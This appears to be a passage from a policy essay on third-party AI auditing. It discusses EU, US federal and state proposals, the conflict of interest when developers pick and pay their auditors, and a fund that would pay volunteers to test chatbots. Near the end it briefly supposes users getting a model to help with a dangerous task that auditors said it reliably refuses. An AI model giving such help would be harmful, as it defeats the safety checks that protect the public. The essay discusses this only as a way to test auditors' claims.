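Several governments now want developers to use outside evaluators, and most of the details known so far let the developer choose which one. The EU's Code of Practice sets out when companies that have signed it need an independent assessment, but each company appoints its own evaluator and can go without one if an early search finds nobody qualified. If few groups can do the work, this exception could let more models reach the market without an outside evaluation.

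The White House accord is even clearer that the companies do the hiring. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The same arrangement produced many false reports in Gujarat, although AI companies face much more public attention than a small textile factory does. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

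Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, only a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. The committee could improve the arrangement somewhat by choosing the auditor itself and receiving the report first. Managers who want to release a model would then have less control over who checks it, although the company would still be paying the auditor.

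Anthropic's chief executive proposes stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for US legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. In an earlier essay, he compared AI models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. That power would give an evaluator's findings consequences, as the regulator's penalties did in Gujarat.

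These powers would improve access more than independence, since Anthropic has so far picked its own evaluators. But the company says it prefers pooled or government funding, so its chief executive's plan could be compatible with a fund like Koivula and Tlaie's. Anthropic can change its mind until a law requires such funding.

### State laws and the market for auditors

In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A registry should help buyers avoid unqualified auditors, but it doesn't by itself change who buys the audits. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits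 and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

Massachusetts could require independent testing of the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk within weeks. Its Senate passed the provision in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the bill fails unless both chambers agree on a text by 5 January. At the federal level, a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section on independent verification.

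Supporters often model AI auditing on financial auditing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms. But accounting firms also depend on their clients for income. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. If AI auditing copies accounting without changing who chooses the auditor, it will have the same conflict of interest.

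Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes another popular model, in which the government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies that opt in gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Competition could lower prices and improve methods. But if companies can choose their verifier, competition can also reward leniency, and licensing did not prevent that in Gujarat.

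The legal benefit could make the problem worse. If a certificate saved a company $100 million in expected damages, the company would have a strong reason to find the verifier most likely to grant one. Amodei, by contrast, argues in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued. Companies would find an audit less attractive if it gave no legal protection, but they would also have less to gain from a lenient one.

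Evaluators don't yet have professional rules that could replace a good law. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, who says people will always suspect a "pay-for-play business" of bias. His answer is an accreditor who checks the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for credible oversight of auditors, and propose graded assurance levels so that readers know what an audit can and can't establish. Both ideas would help with incompetent auditors, but an accreditor would find it harder to catch a competent auditor who avoids awkward questions.

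Reviewers and their clients often negotiate which questions a review will cover. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she always works with clients to define what a good result would be. This is sensible when no standard exists, because the client knows what the product is for, but it also lets the company under review help write the test. Common standards would reduce this influence, but developers help write those too. OpenAI, for example, helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors.

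Much of this has yet to be put into practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, observes that the proposals give much more detail on how federal rules would override state ones than on the assessor institutions. If states lost their powers before a strict system of assessment existed, companies would have less reason to help build one.

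### What would happen to the volunteers?

Paid auditing could discourage people from working unpaid. Someone who tests chatbots in the evenings may lose interest once consultants earn $100 an hour for similar work. The journal trials found little sign of this with modest payments, but they couldn't show what happens when a whole field becomes professional. A more likely problem is that developers with a favourable audit may feel entitled to ignore reports from unpaid outsiders.

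The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Volunteers are some protection against this because they use chatbots in languages and situations that an auditor with a fixed list of tests may never consider.

Auditors could also follow up on volunteers' findings. Suppose a volunteer collects 20 examples suggesting that a chatbot makes up more names in Farsi than in English. The developer could dismiss them as chance, but an auditor could run 1,000 questions in each language, examine the model before its next release and ask the developer for an explanation. The volunteer would have spent a few evenings on the problem, leaving the more expensive work to the auditor.

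Somebody would have to pay for that follow-up. If a fund with $50 million a year set aside 2% for reports from the public, that $1 million would cover 1,000 investigations a year, at ten hours each and $100 an hour. A flood of invented reports like the one that hit curl could quickly use up this money, so the fund would need to screen reports before investigating them.

The fund could also pay the volunteer when an auditor confirms a serious flaw. This would be a bounty judged by someone more neutral than the developer, whose assessments bug hunters often dispute. An auditor spending the fund's money has little reason to reject a valid report, provided the developer has no say in the decision.

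Volunteers could also help check the auditors. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can repeat some of the tests. If an auditor reports that a model reliably refuses to help with a dangerous task and 50 users soon get it to help, the fund has a reason to look at that auditor's other work. This would be cheaper than the back-checks in Gujarat, but it depends on auditors publishing their methods, and it wouldn't work for models that a company uses only internally.
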